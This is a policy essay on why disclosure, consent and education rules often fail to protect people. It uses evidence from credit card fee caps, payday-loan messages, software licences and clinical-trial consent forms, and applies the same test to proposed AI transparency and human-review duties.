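# Why rules that rely on people's understanding often fail to protect them, and what that means for AI rules

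## How a rule can depend on someone's understanding

Many laws rely on someone's understanding to protect people. A lender must state the cost of a loan before the borrower signs. A surgeon must describe an operation and its risks before the patient agrees. Some employers must give their staff a training course, and an airline may let only licensed pilots fly. Lawmakers have begun to write similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Some require a company to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. Others require it to train its employees or give a human reviewer the power to overrule the AI.

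A ban on lead paint protects children even if their parents have never heard of lead poisoning. But some rules protect people by requiring that someone understand something, and these work only if that particular person understands it and acts on it. Whether each of these rules actually protects people is therefore a factual question.

Lawmakers rely heavily on this technique. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred duties to disclose information. State and federal laws impose such duties on businesses such as banks, hospitals, pawnshops, dog breeders, art dealers and traffic schools.

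### Four kinds of rule

A mandated disclosure law requires one party to give another information meant to help the recipient decide well. The US Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires lenders to state their interest rates and fees, became the model for most later American consumer credit laws.

Under a consent rule, the doctor, researcher or website may not go ahead until the person has received the information and agreed. Their agreement makes lawful something that would otherwise have been a legal wrong, and it can leave them with fewer grounds for complaint afterwards.

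An education rule requires teaching, such as a personal finance course at a school or staff training at a firm. The knowledge is general, and the lesson may come years before the decision it is meant to improve. Attendance is often enough to satisfy the rule.

A competence duty is a legal duty to ensure that a person doing a task has the skill for it, usually shown by a test, a period of practice or a licence. Someone who fails a driving test, for example, may not drive alone. A mortgage lender, by contrast, meets its disclosure duty by handing over the document. The borrower signs it, and no one checks what the borrower understood. A licence holder also does the task repeatedly, while a disclosure typically goes to someone who has never faced the choice before.

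All four contrast with a substantive rule, such as a fee cap or a ban, which limits what may be sold or done and works whether or not the customer understands it. (A 2009 US credit card law included both a fee limit and a new disclosure.) In *TMI?*, a review of a later book by Ben-Shahar and Schneider, Bubb (2015) compares the two approaches to fuel economy. The US government revised the fuel-economy labels on new cars and also raised the standards that manufacturers must meet. Officials could predict the effect of the standards fairly easily, but the Environmental Protection Agency had not field-tested the labels and conceded that it might not learn how they would change purchases until they were on the market.

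Substantive rules have drawbacks too. A contributor to The Regulatory Review, an online publication on regulation, warned that minimum quality standards may keep new firms out of a market and remove low-quality options that some consumers would have chosen. Substantive rules also still depend on understanding, because someone in government has to know which fee is too high or which product is too dangerous. But a regulator with a staff can do that work once for everybody.

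### From the notice to the protected person

*Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), the staff summary of a US Federal Trade Commission workshop, describes a model used by psychologists who study warnings. In this model, the reader has to switch attention to the message, keep it there, understand the message, reconcile it with existing beliefs and find a motive to behave differently. Five steps are enough for judging a law. Someone must supply the information, and the person who needs it must notice it, understand it, apply it to the decision at hand, and have the power and options to act.

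Supplying useful information can be hard. About 6,600 American colleges have to publish yearly crime statistics under the Clery Act, a law prompted by the murder of a student in her dormitory. Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that campus officers must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, and that one expert who audits colleges had never found a campus in full compliance. The reports give total crimes instead of rates, so size alone can make a college look dangerous. Good policing can have the same effect, because a college that encourages students to report crimes has more crimes to publish.

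Noticing is hard to measure because people misreport it. In a study presented at the FTC workshop, 80% of participants said they had read at least half of the risk warning in an advertisement for an allergy medicine. Eye tracking showed that most had not read it. They had assumed it contained things they already knew, or that the risk was too low to matter.

People who do read may not understand what they read. A standard numeracy test has three questions: how often a coin comes up heads in 1,000 tosses, what 1% of 1,000 is, and how to turn 1 in 1,000 into a percentage. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study of women of above-average literacy in which 30% got none of the three right and 16% got them all. Replacing numbers with words can make people understand even less. In European Union guidelines on medicines, a "common" side effect affects 1 to 10% of users. On average, patients took the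 word to mean about 45%, and doctors about 25%.

Applying the information is a separate skill. *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by the Australian and Dutch financial regulators (ASIC and AFM), draws on research by the economist Pete Lunn and colleagues into how people tell good deals from bad ones. When people had to weigh more than two or three features of a product, their judgments became very inaccurate, and education and numeracy helped only a little.

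The last step depends on whether the reader's circumstances let him act on what he has understood. Ben-Shahar and Schneider invented a character called Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure he meets in a day. When his car breaks down, the repair shop phones with the price of parts and labour. For once, he wants the information and easily understands it, and he thinks the price is inflated. But he agrees to pay because the car is already at the shop and towing it to another would be impractical.

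Because each step works only on the people who passed the one before, losses multiply. Take some invented numbers. A lender sends 1,000 borrowers a notice about a costly feature of their loans. Half of them open it, which leaves 500. Of those, 30% read it, which leaves 150. Half of the readers understand it, and 40% of the 75 who understand it act on it:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 30

No single figure in that line is absurdly low, yet only 3% of borrowers act on the notice. If the lender rewrote it so that every reader understood it, the number who act would double to 60, and the other 940 borrowers would be no better off. The original notice may have protected fewer than 30 people, since some of the 30 who acted might have asked about the feature without it.

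### Why a better test score may not be a better decision

Regulators often judge a disclosure by a comprehension test, in which people look at a document and then answer questions about it. Everyone in the test has opened and looked at the document because the experimenter put it in front of them. In the invented example, the test would measure only the third of the four fractions in the line.

Mortgage disclosures are tested under different conditions from those in which borrowers receive them. At the FTC workshop, the designer Susan Kleimann described how her team had refined a set of disclosures through 18 rounds of interviews and then tried them on 858 people in 20 places. Participants had to compare loans and choose between them, not just recall what the forms said. This testing is hard to fault. But in The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and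 Schneider point out that at a real mortgage closing, such a form is one of at least 50 the borrower receives, in a stack that can easily exceed a hundred pages.

Decisions can also change when knowledge doesn't improve. When some chain restaurants posted calorie counts, according to a study that Bubb discusses, surveys found no statistically significant improvement in what customers knew about calories, so the policy would have failed a comprehension test. But more customers mentioned calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice, and they cut their calories even when they later bought from shops that posted no counts. Bubb interprets the numbers as a nudge that made calories more prominent in a quick choice.

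People may also understand a disclosure and end up worse off. The report by ASIC and AFM lists cases in which disclosure increased people's trust in advisers who had a conflict of interest, since admitting a conflict can make an adviser seem honest.

To compare such results, researchers need a common scale, because some are in test marks and others in dollars. They use the effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a course raises the average test mark from 60 to 65, and marks have a standard deviation of 20. The effect size is 5/20, or 0.25. If marks follow a bell curve, the average person who took the course scores higher than about 60% of those who did not. Suppose the course also raises average monthly savings from $100 to $104, and savings have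 a standard deviation of $80. That effect size is 4/80, or 0.05, a fifth of the effect on knowledge.

### The general case against disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider drew a very broad conclusion from evidence of this kind. In a 2011 article and a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, they argue that mandated disclosure regularly fails and that no redesign will fix it, because success would require lawmakers, the firms that disclose and the people who receive the disclosures to do too many unlikely things in a row.

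They start from the fact that people do not read, which they consider sensible. Most people do not want to research every important decision in their lives, and many ask an expert or a friend. Richard Posner, a celebrated American judge, admitted that he signed the papers for a home loan without reading them.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also describe overload, which is too much material within one document. They argue that the usual remedy, simplifying the language, can lengthen the document, because technical terms pack complex ideas into few words and a writer limited to plain words needs many more. One attempt to simplify the warning that American police read to suspects crammed several of its parts into a 32-word sentence.

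Their most original point is that even if each disclosure is sensible alone, together they are impossible to keep up with. Their example is Chris Consumer, who reads 3,350 words of terms before he looks at the sports scores and a 2,023-word privacy notice at the pharmacy. After also reading disclosures from a wedding registry, an airline and a children's soccer league, he doesn't get to his football game that evening until midway through the third quarter. Their essay for The Regulatory Review compares human attention to a common pasture. Every lawmaker who mandates a disclosure uses some of that attention, but none has to count how much the others have used, and no single agency has the authority to reduce the total.

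Chris is hypothetical, and nobody has measured how much one more notice reduces the attention a person gives to the rest of their day. The argument is still hard to dismiss, because it holds no matter how good any one form becomes. It also applies to AI notices that haven't been written yet, since they will add to the notices people already receive.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider would drop disclosures that do not work, without waiting for a replacement. In their book they concede that a mandate may sometimes help, but they want a presumption against all of them.

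### What the critics answer

Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with roughly 85% of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument. Craswell, a law professor who once worked at the Federal Trade Commission, accepts that lawmakers mandate disclosure too often and that the effects are often small or even negative, but objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider never say what would count as success. A notice that improves the decisions of 14% of consumers may or may not be a failure, depending on what it cost and what else the law could have done. Craswell adds that most studies of disclosure record what people say they believe or expect to buy, because researchers seldom have data on real purchases.

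Craswell also separates two goals of disclosure that need different evidence. Let *s* be the true safety of a product and *r* a buyer's estimate of it. A static disclosure should help people choose among existing products, and it succeeds if it moves *r* closer to *s*. A dynamic disclosure should push sellers to make better products. Its success depends on how much *r* changes when *s* changes, which Craswell writes as ∂r/∂s and which should ideally equal 1. If it is one half, a seller who makes a product safer gets credit for only half of the improvement and will invest too little in safety.

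A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If every packet of food carries the same warning about salt, shoppers may learn that salt is dangerous but stop noticing which brand has less of it.

This distinction weakens any conclusion based on how few people read. The 30 borrowers in the invented example might be enough to make the lender drop the costly feature, which would also benefit the 970 who never opened anything. *Disclosure as Distribution*, a response to both Craswell and the original article, notes that Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves allow for such an effect in markets with some sophisticated buyers, such as the securities market. But the effect depends on the seller being unable to treat careful buyers differently from everyone else. If a lender can quietly waive a fee for anyone who complains, the other 970 keep paying it.

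Some rules that rely on people's understanding have worked. Before a US law of 1990 required nutrition labels, makers of salad dressing typically labelled their low-fat products but not their high-fat ones. A study by Alan Mathios, which Bubb considers the most convincing on the subject, found that sales of the dressings with the most fat fell significantly after the law took effect. Salad dressing is close to the easiest case for such a rule, because shoppers need only one number, buy the product repeatedly, and can find the alternative on the same shelf, none of which is true of a mortgage.

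*Defending Disclosure*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by legal studies professor Eric Orts, gives more counter-examples, including the Energy Star label for efficient appliances and the financial reports of listed companies. Orts lists them without measuring their effects. Some of his other examples, such as passports and tax returns, are irrelevant because they give information to the state and do not help a weaker party decide. The essay's stronger objection is that the book mixes government mandates with the boilerplate that companies write to protect themselves.

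Writing in The Regulatory Review, Willis (2015) makes a different criticism in *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease*, calling disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating". One example is the yo-yo car sale, in which a dealer takes the customer's old car and hands over the keys to a new one before any lender has approved the loan. The dealer may then call back to say that the financing has fallen through and offer a more expensive loan to someone who no longer has the old car. The law could forbid this practice, but a better notice would not prevent it, because a poor notice did not cause it. On this view, the poor record of disclosure mainly reflects how often legislators chose it over a rule that might have worked. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also say that disclosure drives out better regulation, but they put more trust in the market to fill the gap.

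Willis also notes that better-off customers use disclosed information to get better deals, while disadvantaged customers do not. If the 30 borrowers who act mostly have savings and a degree, the notice has helped those who needed it least, and an average over all 1,000 would not show this.

In another article, whose abstract appeared on the blog of the consumer group Public Citizen, Willis proposed a different duty, under which firms would have to demonstrate that their customers understand what they buy. A firm with a confusing product would then have to explain it better or simplify it. This duty would use the same test as competence duties but place the burden on the seller.

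Some people would defend disclosure whatever its measured effects, because they believe a person has a right to know. *Disclosure as Distribution* points out that for them a notice succeeds once it is delivered. Their position is coherent, but it is a claim about respect and gives no reason to expect that anyone will be safer.

Bubb's own position is the easiest to defend. Without presuming for or against disclosure, Bubb argues that regulators should test each mandate in the field, compare it with bans and standards, and keep what works. Bubb expects that honest testing would lead to the repeal of many existing mandates, and doubts the conclusions of an earlier, more optimistic book that rated six of eight disclosure policies as at least moderately effective.

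### AI duties by whose understanding they need

The same test applies to AI rules. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine whether compliance with four popular proposals for American AI law (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) is feasible and would materially reduce the harm that prompted each one. They argue that the remedy often does not match the harm. For example, a disclosure to a government agency is of little use if the agency lacks the technical staff to verify it.

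Automation bias, a difficulty specific to people who work with machines, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a loan officer might see that an applicant has a steady salary and no debts, but still reject the application because the software's output is "reject". The officer has noticed the relevant facts and may understand that the software makes mistakes, but fails at the fourth step, which is applying that knowledge to the case.

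The duties in AI rules therefore differ considerably in what they require and from whom. A chatbot user may look at a notice for one second. An auditor may have training and weeks to work, but see only the documents the company chose to hand over.

| Whose understanding | The duty, in outline | What has to happen before it protects anyone |
|---|---|---|
| User | A company tells people that they are dealing with an AI system | The user notices, and relies on the system less or differently where that is wise |
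| Employee | An employer takes steps to give staff a working knowledge of AI | Staff use that knowledge when a system errs in their own work |
| Reviewer | A person monitors the system and can disregard, override or stop it | The reviewer recognises a wrong output and has the time and authority to reject it |
| Affected person | An organisation tells someone that AI played a part in a decision about them, or explains the decision | The person can spot an error and has a way to contest it |
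| Regulator and auditor | A company submits or publishes a bias audit or safety report | An expert can verify the contents, and someone can make the company change the system |

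## Credit cards: a fee cap and a disclosure in the same law

Bubb wants regulators to compare disclosures with caps and bans in the field, but this is usually difficult because governments seldom try both approaches on the same customers at the same time. The US Congress did both in 2009 with the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act, or CARD Act, which limited several fees on consumer credit cards and required a new notice on monthly statements.

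Before the Act, customers who spent beyond their credit limit often paid an over-limit fee, and nearly everyone who paid late was charged $40. From February 2010, a bank could charge an over-limit fee only if the customer had expressly agreed to such fees. From August 2010, it could charge a late fee of at most $25, or $35 if one of the customer's previous six payments had also been late. The over-limit rule requires consent rather than capping the fee, but it still protects people who ignore it, because a customer who hasn't heard of the rule won't have agreed to the fee.

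From February 2010, the new notice compared two ways of paying off the balance. It showed how long repayment would take, and the total cost, if the customer made only the minimum payments. It also showed the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months, and the total cost of paying that way. At the average interest rate of the time, someone who owed $3,000 would need to pay about $111 a month to finish in 36 months. At a steady $60 a month, close to a typical minimum payment, it would take nearly seven years.

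### Comparing consumer cards with business cards

In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) measured the effects of both parts of the law. They used monthly records that a federal bank regulator had collected on 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks.

The researchers compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which Congress had left out of the Act. Looking only at consumer cards before and after the Act would have been misleading, because the country was recovering from a financial crisis and people's debts were changing anyway. Small-business cards went through the same recovery, and they otherwise work much like consumer cards: the owner personally guarantees the debt, the bank checks the owner's personal credit score, and many owners use the card for private purchases.

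The method, called difference-in-differences, takes one change away from another:

effect of the law = change on consumer cards − change on small-business cards

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fees fell by 6 points on consumer cards and 1 point on business cards. The estimated effect of the law is a fall of 5 points, because the recovery would presumably have brought the other point anyway. This estimate is valid only if fees on the two kinds of card would have moved in parallel without the law. Nobody can prove that, but fees, interest charges and credit limits had each moved similarly on both kinds of card before the Act. And in February 2010, over-limit fees dropped almost to zero on consumer cards but did not change abruptly on business cards.

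### What each part of the law saved

Agarwal and colleagues express costs as a share of the average daily balance, which is what a customer owes averaged over the days of the billing cycle. This puts fees on the same scale as an interest rate. For customers with credit scores below 660, roughly the bottom 30%, fees fell by more than 5.3% of balances a year, from a starting level of 14.7%. For everyone else they fell by about 0.5%. The low-score accounts held 23% of the debt, so the overall saving was:

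0.23 × 5.3% + 0.77 × 0.5% ≈ 1.6%

Americans owed $744 billion on credit cards in early 2010, and 1.6% of that is $11.9 billion a year.

The disclosure had a much smaller effect. The share of accounts paying roughly the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Repayments vary so much with the seasons that the researchers could not tell whether these customers would otherwise have paid less or more. To calculate the most the notice could have saved, they assumed that everyone who switched would otherwise have paid nothing. Customers who paid nothing owed $2,957 on average, at 21.7% interest. Such a customer would save about $2 of interest a month, or $24 a year, by paying the 36-month amount. Since only 0.4% of accounts switched, the saving averages about 10 cents a year across all accounts.

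| | Fee limits | Payoff disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer had to do | Nothing | Read the statement and pay more |
| Measured change | Fees fell by 1.6% of average daily balances a year, and by more than 5.3% for scores below 660 | Share paying about the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points |
| Saving per account per year | $22.58 | At most about $0.10 |
| National saving per year | $11.9 billion | At most about $57 million |

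The fee limits saved at least 200 times as much as the disclosure, even though the disclosure was aimed at interest, which was the larger cost. The average account paid $168 a year in interest and $58 in fees.

The $57 million ceiling could be a little too low, because it assumes that the customer's balance stays the same. When someone pays more every month, the balance shrinks and the interest savings grow. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would be less than 5% of what the fee limits saved.

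Many customers probably never saw the notice, because banks often put it only on the full monthly statement, which online customers had to open as a separate file and rarely did. A more visible notice might have worked better. Among accounts with balances above $1,000, where banks were less likely to leave out the 36-month figure, about 0.8% switched.

The fee limits worked without customers changing their behaviour. Banks went on approving most purchases above the credit limit but stopped charging for them. Customers paid late as often as before, but each late payment cost them less. Some of this saving faded as customers who repeatedly paid late became liable for the higher fee. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The impact of consumer financial regulation*, a summary by the same researchers, nearly two-thirds of late fees were at the $35 level by the end of the study.

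### Why interest charges did not rise

Opponents of the Act had warned that banks would recover the lost fees elsewhere, and some supporters of fee limits shared this worry. Agarwal and colleagues found no increase in other fees and no cut in credit limits, and their best estimate of the rise in interest charges was about zero.

They explain this with an economic argument. If competition has driven banks' profits to zero, a bank that loses $50 in fees must raise $50 somewhere else or stop lending. If banks do make a profit but customers keep track of every fee, those customers care only about the total price. If $200 was the most profitable total before the law, it still is, and the bank will collect it in whatever mix of fees and interest the law allows. A fee limit can lower the total only if banks have profits to lose and customers overlook the fee. In that case, the interest rate, which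 customers do notice, is already at its most profitable level, and raising it would drive borrowers away.

Both conditions seem to have held. The researchers estimate that card lending earned a return on equity of more than 10%, over five times the average for the financial sector. Customers did not pay late more often when late fees fell, which suggests that they had not been taking the fee into account. So a fee limit can work because of the same inattention that makes a disclosure weak.

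Other fee limits have done less for the consumers they were meant to help. *The Salience Theory of Consumer Financial Regulation* (Sarin, 2018) compares the CARD Act with the Durbin Amendment of 2010, which limited the fees that shops pay to banks when customers use debit cards. Shops know this fee well, since it is often their largest operating cost after labour. Banks raised fees on customers' accounts to make up for the lost revenue, which priced some poorer people out of banking, and shops passed on little of what they saved. The share of lost revenue that banks recovered is disputed, and Agarwal and colleagues cite another study that estimates it at only about 30%.

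The evidence on the CARD Act has gaps too. The researchers' estimate of how far banks replaced lost fees with higher interest is imprecise, and it rules out only an offset of more than 61% of the fee savings. Even if banks recovered 61% from all their customers, customers would still save about $4.6 billion a year, some 80 times the most the disclosure could have saved. The Act also restricted interest rate rises on existing accounts, which might have held rates down. The researchers therefore checked new accounts, where banks had more freedom, and found no rise large enough to replace the lost fees.

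The data end in December 2011, too early to show whether banks later invented new fees or left the market. The estimate for new accounts is also too noisy to rule out that fewer people with low credit scores could get a card. And comparing consumer cards with business cards would miss any change that banks made equally to both, such as a rise in interest rates.

### Can a few careful readers protect the rest?

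Inattention might matter less if a few careful customers forced sellers to offer everyone better terms. Economists call this the informed minority argument. In the best-known version, Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde gave a numerical example in which a third of buyers had to be informed for this to work.

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and recorded who opened the licence agreement, the contract that governs how a buyer may use the software. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened it, and most of those read no more than a small part.

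The count of readers was generous, because it included anyone who had the licence on screen for at least a second, as Bakos and colleagues explain in a 2009 draft based on a smaller sample. They tried several definitions of a shopper, from anyone who viewed two pages of a site to people who had begun to pay, and the result barely changed. They also estimated that adding one term in the buyer's favour, a promise of maintenance and support, would cost a seller more than losing every customer who read the licence.

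Making the licence more prominent does not seem to help. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that prominence had little effect on how many people read it, and that those who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided.

The study weakens the hope that people who read disclosures indirectly protect those who don't. In the invented example of the lender's notice, 3% of borrowers acted on it, at least 15 times the share of software shoppers who opened the licence. The study does not prove that software licences are unfair, since a company may offer decent terms to protect its reputation. Licences are also an extreme case, because most buyers will never need the terms, while millions of cardholders pay a late fee every year.

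### A disclosure that reduced borrowing

Payday loans are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. In 2008, a typical American lender charged $15 to $17 for every $100 borrowed, an annual interest rate of more than 400%. Lenders already had to state that rate on the loan forms. Bertrand and Morse (2010), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested whether better information would change what borrowers did.

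The researchers worked with a large payday lender at 77 of its shops, printing messages on the envelopes in which staff hand over the cash. One message compared the annual rate on a payday loan, 443%, with the rates on credit cards, car loans and subprime mortgages. Another added up the fees for owing $300, which come to $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, compared with $2.50 and $15 on a credit card. A third showed how many times people typically renew a loan before they repay it. A comparison group got the ordinary envelope. The researchers randomly assigned an envelope type to each shop each day, then used the lender's records to track what 1,441 customers borrowed over roughly the next four months.

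Customers with the ordinary envelope borrowed in 54% of the pay periods that followed. The dollar message cut this by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11%. It also reduced the average amount borrowed by $55 per pay period, which saves about $8 at a fee of $15 per $100. The other two messages had smaller and less certain effects on how often people borrowed, but the experiment was too small to establish that the dollar message worked better. A savings planner included in some envelopes had no detectable effect.

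The credit card notice affected only about 4 in every 1,000 accounts, while the dollar message prevented borrowing in about 59 of every 1,000 pay periods. The notice's effect looks almost as large in relative terms, since a rise of 0.4 points on 5.3% is nearly 8%.

The content of the messages cannot be the whole explanation, because the credit card notice also gave total costs in dollars and compared two options. The payday message was much harder to miss, because borrowers received it by hand, wrapped around the money, whereas cardholders had to find theirs in a statement. Sarin reports a similar success in the United Kingdom, where text messages warning of a low balance made customers substantially less likely to run up overdraft charges.

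The payday message also corrected a specific mistake. In a phone survey of 185 of the borrowers, most of those who guessed the cost of borrowing $300 for three months gave the fee for a single pay period. Borrowers could also use the information soon, at the next payday, since the average customer had taken about nine loans in the past year. These explanations are plausible but untested, because Bertrand and Morse combined several psychological ideas in each message and could not tell which had worked.

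The dollar message had the least effect on borrowers with a college degree, which is evidence against Willis's claim that disclosures mainly help better-off customers. But only about a fifth of the customers staff approached agreed to take part. The records also left out loans from other lenders, though the effect was about as large in the few places with little or no competition.

The lender's cooperation may have mattered as much as the design. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the blog Credit Slips, objects that the experiment held the lender's behaviour fixed, which seriously limits how far the result applies elsewhere. A lender required by law to print the same table could tell its staff to explain it away or put the cash in a different envelope. Even with a willing lender, customers who saw the dollar message still borrowed in nearly half of the following pay periods. Bertrand and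 Morse leave open whether those customers misunderstood the message or needed the money.

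## Consent forms in medicine and research

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, requires doctors to make sure that a person has understood the information about a trial before asking for consent. Few consumer disclosures have to meet such a high standard; a payday lender, for example, does not have to find out whether a borrower has understood the price of a loan. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested how often trials meet the Declaration's standard in practice.

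### What a signature shows

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) breaks informed consent into five parts. The researcher must disclose the purpose of the study, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. The participant must be mentally capable of deciding, understand the information and how it applies to them, and be free from coercion. The fifth part is the decision itself.

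The signature on a consent form records the patient's decision. It is also reasonable evidence that the patient received the information, and *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices*, a study of doctors in South Africa, describes it as one way to show that a conversation took place. But it is poor evidence that the patient understood, and so is the patient's own belief that they did. In an Argentine study of 105 rheumatology patients, cited in *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), 51% rated their knowledge of their trial as high, but only 14% scored high when tested.

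### How much participants understand

Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of people, mostly trial participants or the parents of children in trials. About three-quarters knew that they were taking part in research, that it was voluntary and that they could leave at any time. But only 52% understood randomisation, in which chance determines who gets which treatment, 53% understood placebos, or dummy treatments, and 55% could name at least one risk.

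People who do not understand randomisation may assume that a doctor picked the best treatment for them. *Informed Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) cites a survey of American cancer patients in which 29% thought the treatment in their trial had already been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure.

Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement in any of these figures over 30 years. They suggest that understanding may have reached its maximum, that trials have become more complicated, that researchers have not tried hard enough, or that the data could not reveal an improvement. The last possibility is hard to exclude because the questions and the kinds of patient varied between studies, which could easily hide a rise of a few points, though probably not a large one.

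The documents are partly at fault. For *Trial participants’ self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets* (2024), Shiely, Murphy and colleagues collected 280 leaflets from trials in Ireland and the United Kingdom. Twenty-one did not explain randomisation at all.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed 14 studies, and the results varied enormously from one to the next.

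| What participants had to understand | Tam and colleagues, pooled share | Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, lowest and highest results |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw | 76% | 63% to 100% |
| Risks and side effects | 67% | 7% to 100% |
| Randomisation | 52% | 10% to 96% |

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority of patients understood randomisation, placebos and risks. But their own figures show that in most of the studies that asked about randomisation, about half or more of the participants understood it.

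Much of the variation comes from differences in the tests. Some researchers questioned people before they had signed anything, and others waited up to five years. One study let participants look up the answers in the consent form, while the rest tested their memory. Tam and colleagues found that people did worse on several topics when they had to answer in their own words, probably because a list of possible answers allows guessing. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants got about 90% of the factual questions right, but only 35% correctly answered the one question requiring an inference. Patients deciding whether to join a trial have to draw inferences too, so a high score on factual questions may overstate their understanding.

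Understanding also varies between groups of participants. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary.

### What raises understanding

Better writing can help people understand consent forms. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues gave 334 American adults one of three forms describing the same stroke-prevention trial (*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, 2026). The forms were the 21-page original that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in the real trial, a 14-page version with simpler language and tables, and a 3-page summary. Readers of the original answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the 14-page version and 69% for the summary. The 14-page version had 44% fewer words than the original, although Ben-Shahar and Schneider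 warn that plain language can make a document longer.

The participants in that experiment were only imagining that they were patients, and timers on each page encouraged them to read it all, so real patients may gain less. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent. Rewritten forms had an average effect size on understanding of 2.23 when people imagined joining a study, but 0.57 when the study was real. The second figure comes from only three experiments and is not statistically significant.

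Longer conversations significantly raised understanding in three of the six trials that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed. In one trial, an extra phone call from a cancer nurse raised scores from 66% to 83%. The average benefit is unclear because the effect size is 0.53 in the review's abstract but 1.03 in its results.

Doctors can also ask patients to explain the information back to them, a technique called teach-back, and correct any mistakes. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (2022) cites a review in which interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to work best before surgery. Few studies have examined the technique in surgery, and few doctors use it. In a 2021 survey of American hospital doctors in training, only 17% said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

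Videos have a weaker record. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (2026), Gouda, Glover and colleagues tested them on 1,535 people considering a real study of obesity and heart disease. Some received only the 11-page text, while others also got a 13-minute video presented by a doctor, an actor playing a patient, or an animation. The videos did not significantly change how many people joined. Among those who joined, 84% to 87% of each group passed a seven-question test.

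Higher scores have not usually changed how many people agree to take part. The three forms that Emanuel and colleagues tested produced no significant difference in people's stated willingness to join. Nishimura and colleagues found that enrolment in real studies stayed the same or rose in all but one of the trials that recorded it. Enrolment fell in a trial that required doctors to tell cancer patients everything, which raised understanding from 62% to 74%. Total enrolment can hide changes in individual decisions, though. If a clearer form persuades ten people to join and ten others to refuse, the total stays the same.

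### Decision aids

Research on decision aids comes closer to measuring whether people choose well. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the options for a treatment or test, with the benefits and harms of each, and helps patients work out what matters most to them. Patients use it in addition to talking with a doctor.

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) is the latest review of these aids by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge by about 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the share of people with an accurate idea of the risks. Consultations took only a minute and a half longer when doctors used an aid during them.

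People with a decision aid were also 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. This is the most relevant result but one of the less certain ones. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a summary for the public, rates confidence in it as moderate because only 21 of the trials contributed to it. The measure also requires the choice to be informed, so part of the increase may reflect the improvement in knowledge.

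Decision aids did change some people's choices. In an earlier edition of the review, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2014) found that patients with a decision aid were 21% less likely to choose major elective surgery and 13% less likely to choose a PSA test, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer. However, *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) combined earlier reviews and found that decision aids improved knowledge about cancer screening but did not significantly change how many people had it.

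Decision aids have advantages that most mandated disclosures lack. The patient is about to make one important decision, has real alternatives and can usually ask a doctor about them. A borrower signing 50 forms at a mortgage closing has almost none of these advantages.

### Can people authorise what they have not understood?

If valid consent requires people to understand everything researchers must disclose, much medical research proceeds without valid consent. Yet hardly anyone has called for that research to stop. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel of experts who agreed on which facts people must understand before donating samples to a biobank. The experts then learned that a third of potential donors still did not understand all of these facts after a second attempt. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to turn those donors away.

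Millum and Bromwich think this reluctance may be justified. They argue that the main purpose of disclosure is to prevent researchers from controlling someone's decision by hiding or distorting information. They ask readers to imagine two trials of a drug with several risks. In the first, the researcher knows only about risks A and B and discloses both, adding that there may be others. In the second, the researcher also knows about risk C but doesn't mention it. Both participants understand the same facts, but only the first has given valid consent, so the difference must lie in what the researcher did.

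Consent still requires some understanding. If a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient mishears the request as a question about traffic, a "yes" does not authorise the blood draw. Millum and Bromwich conclude that people must understand that they are being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they would be allowing someone to do. People need not understand the risks, since they can validly agree to take a drug whose risks nobody yet knows.

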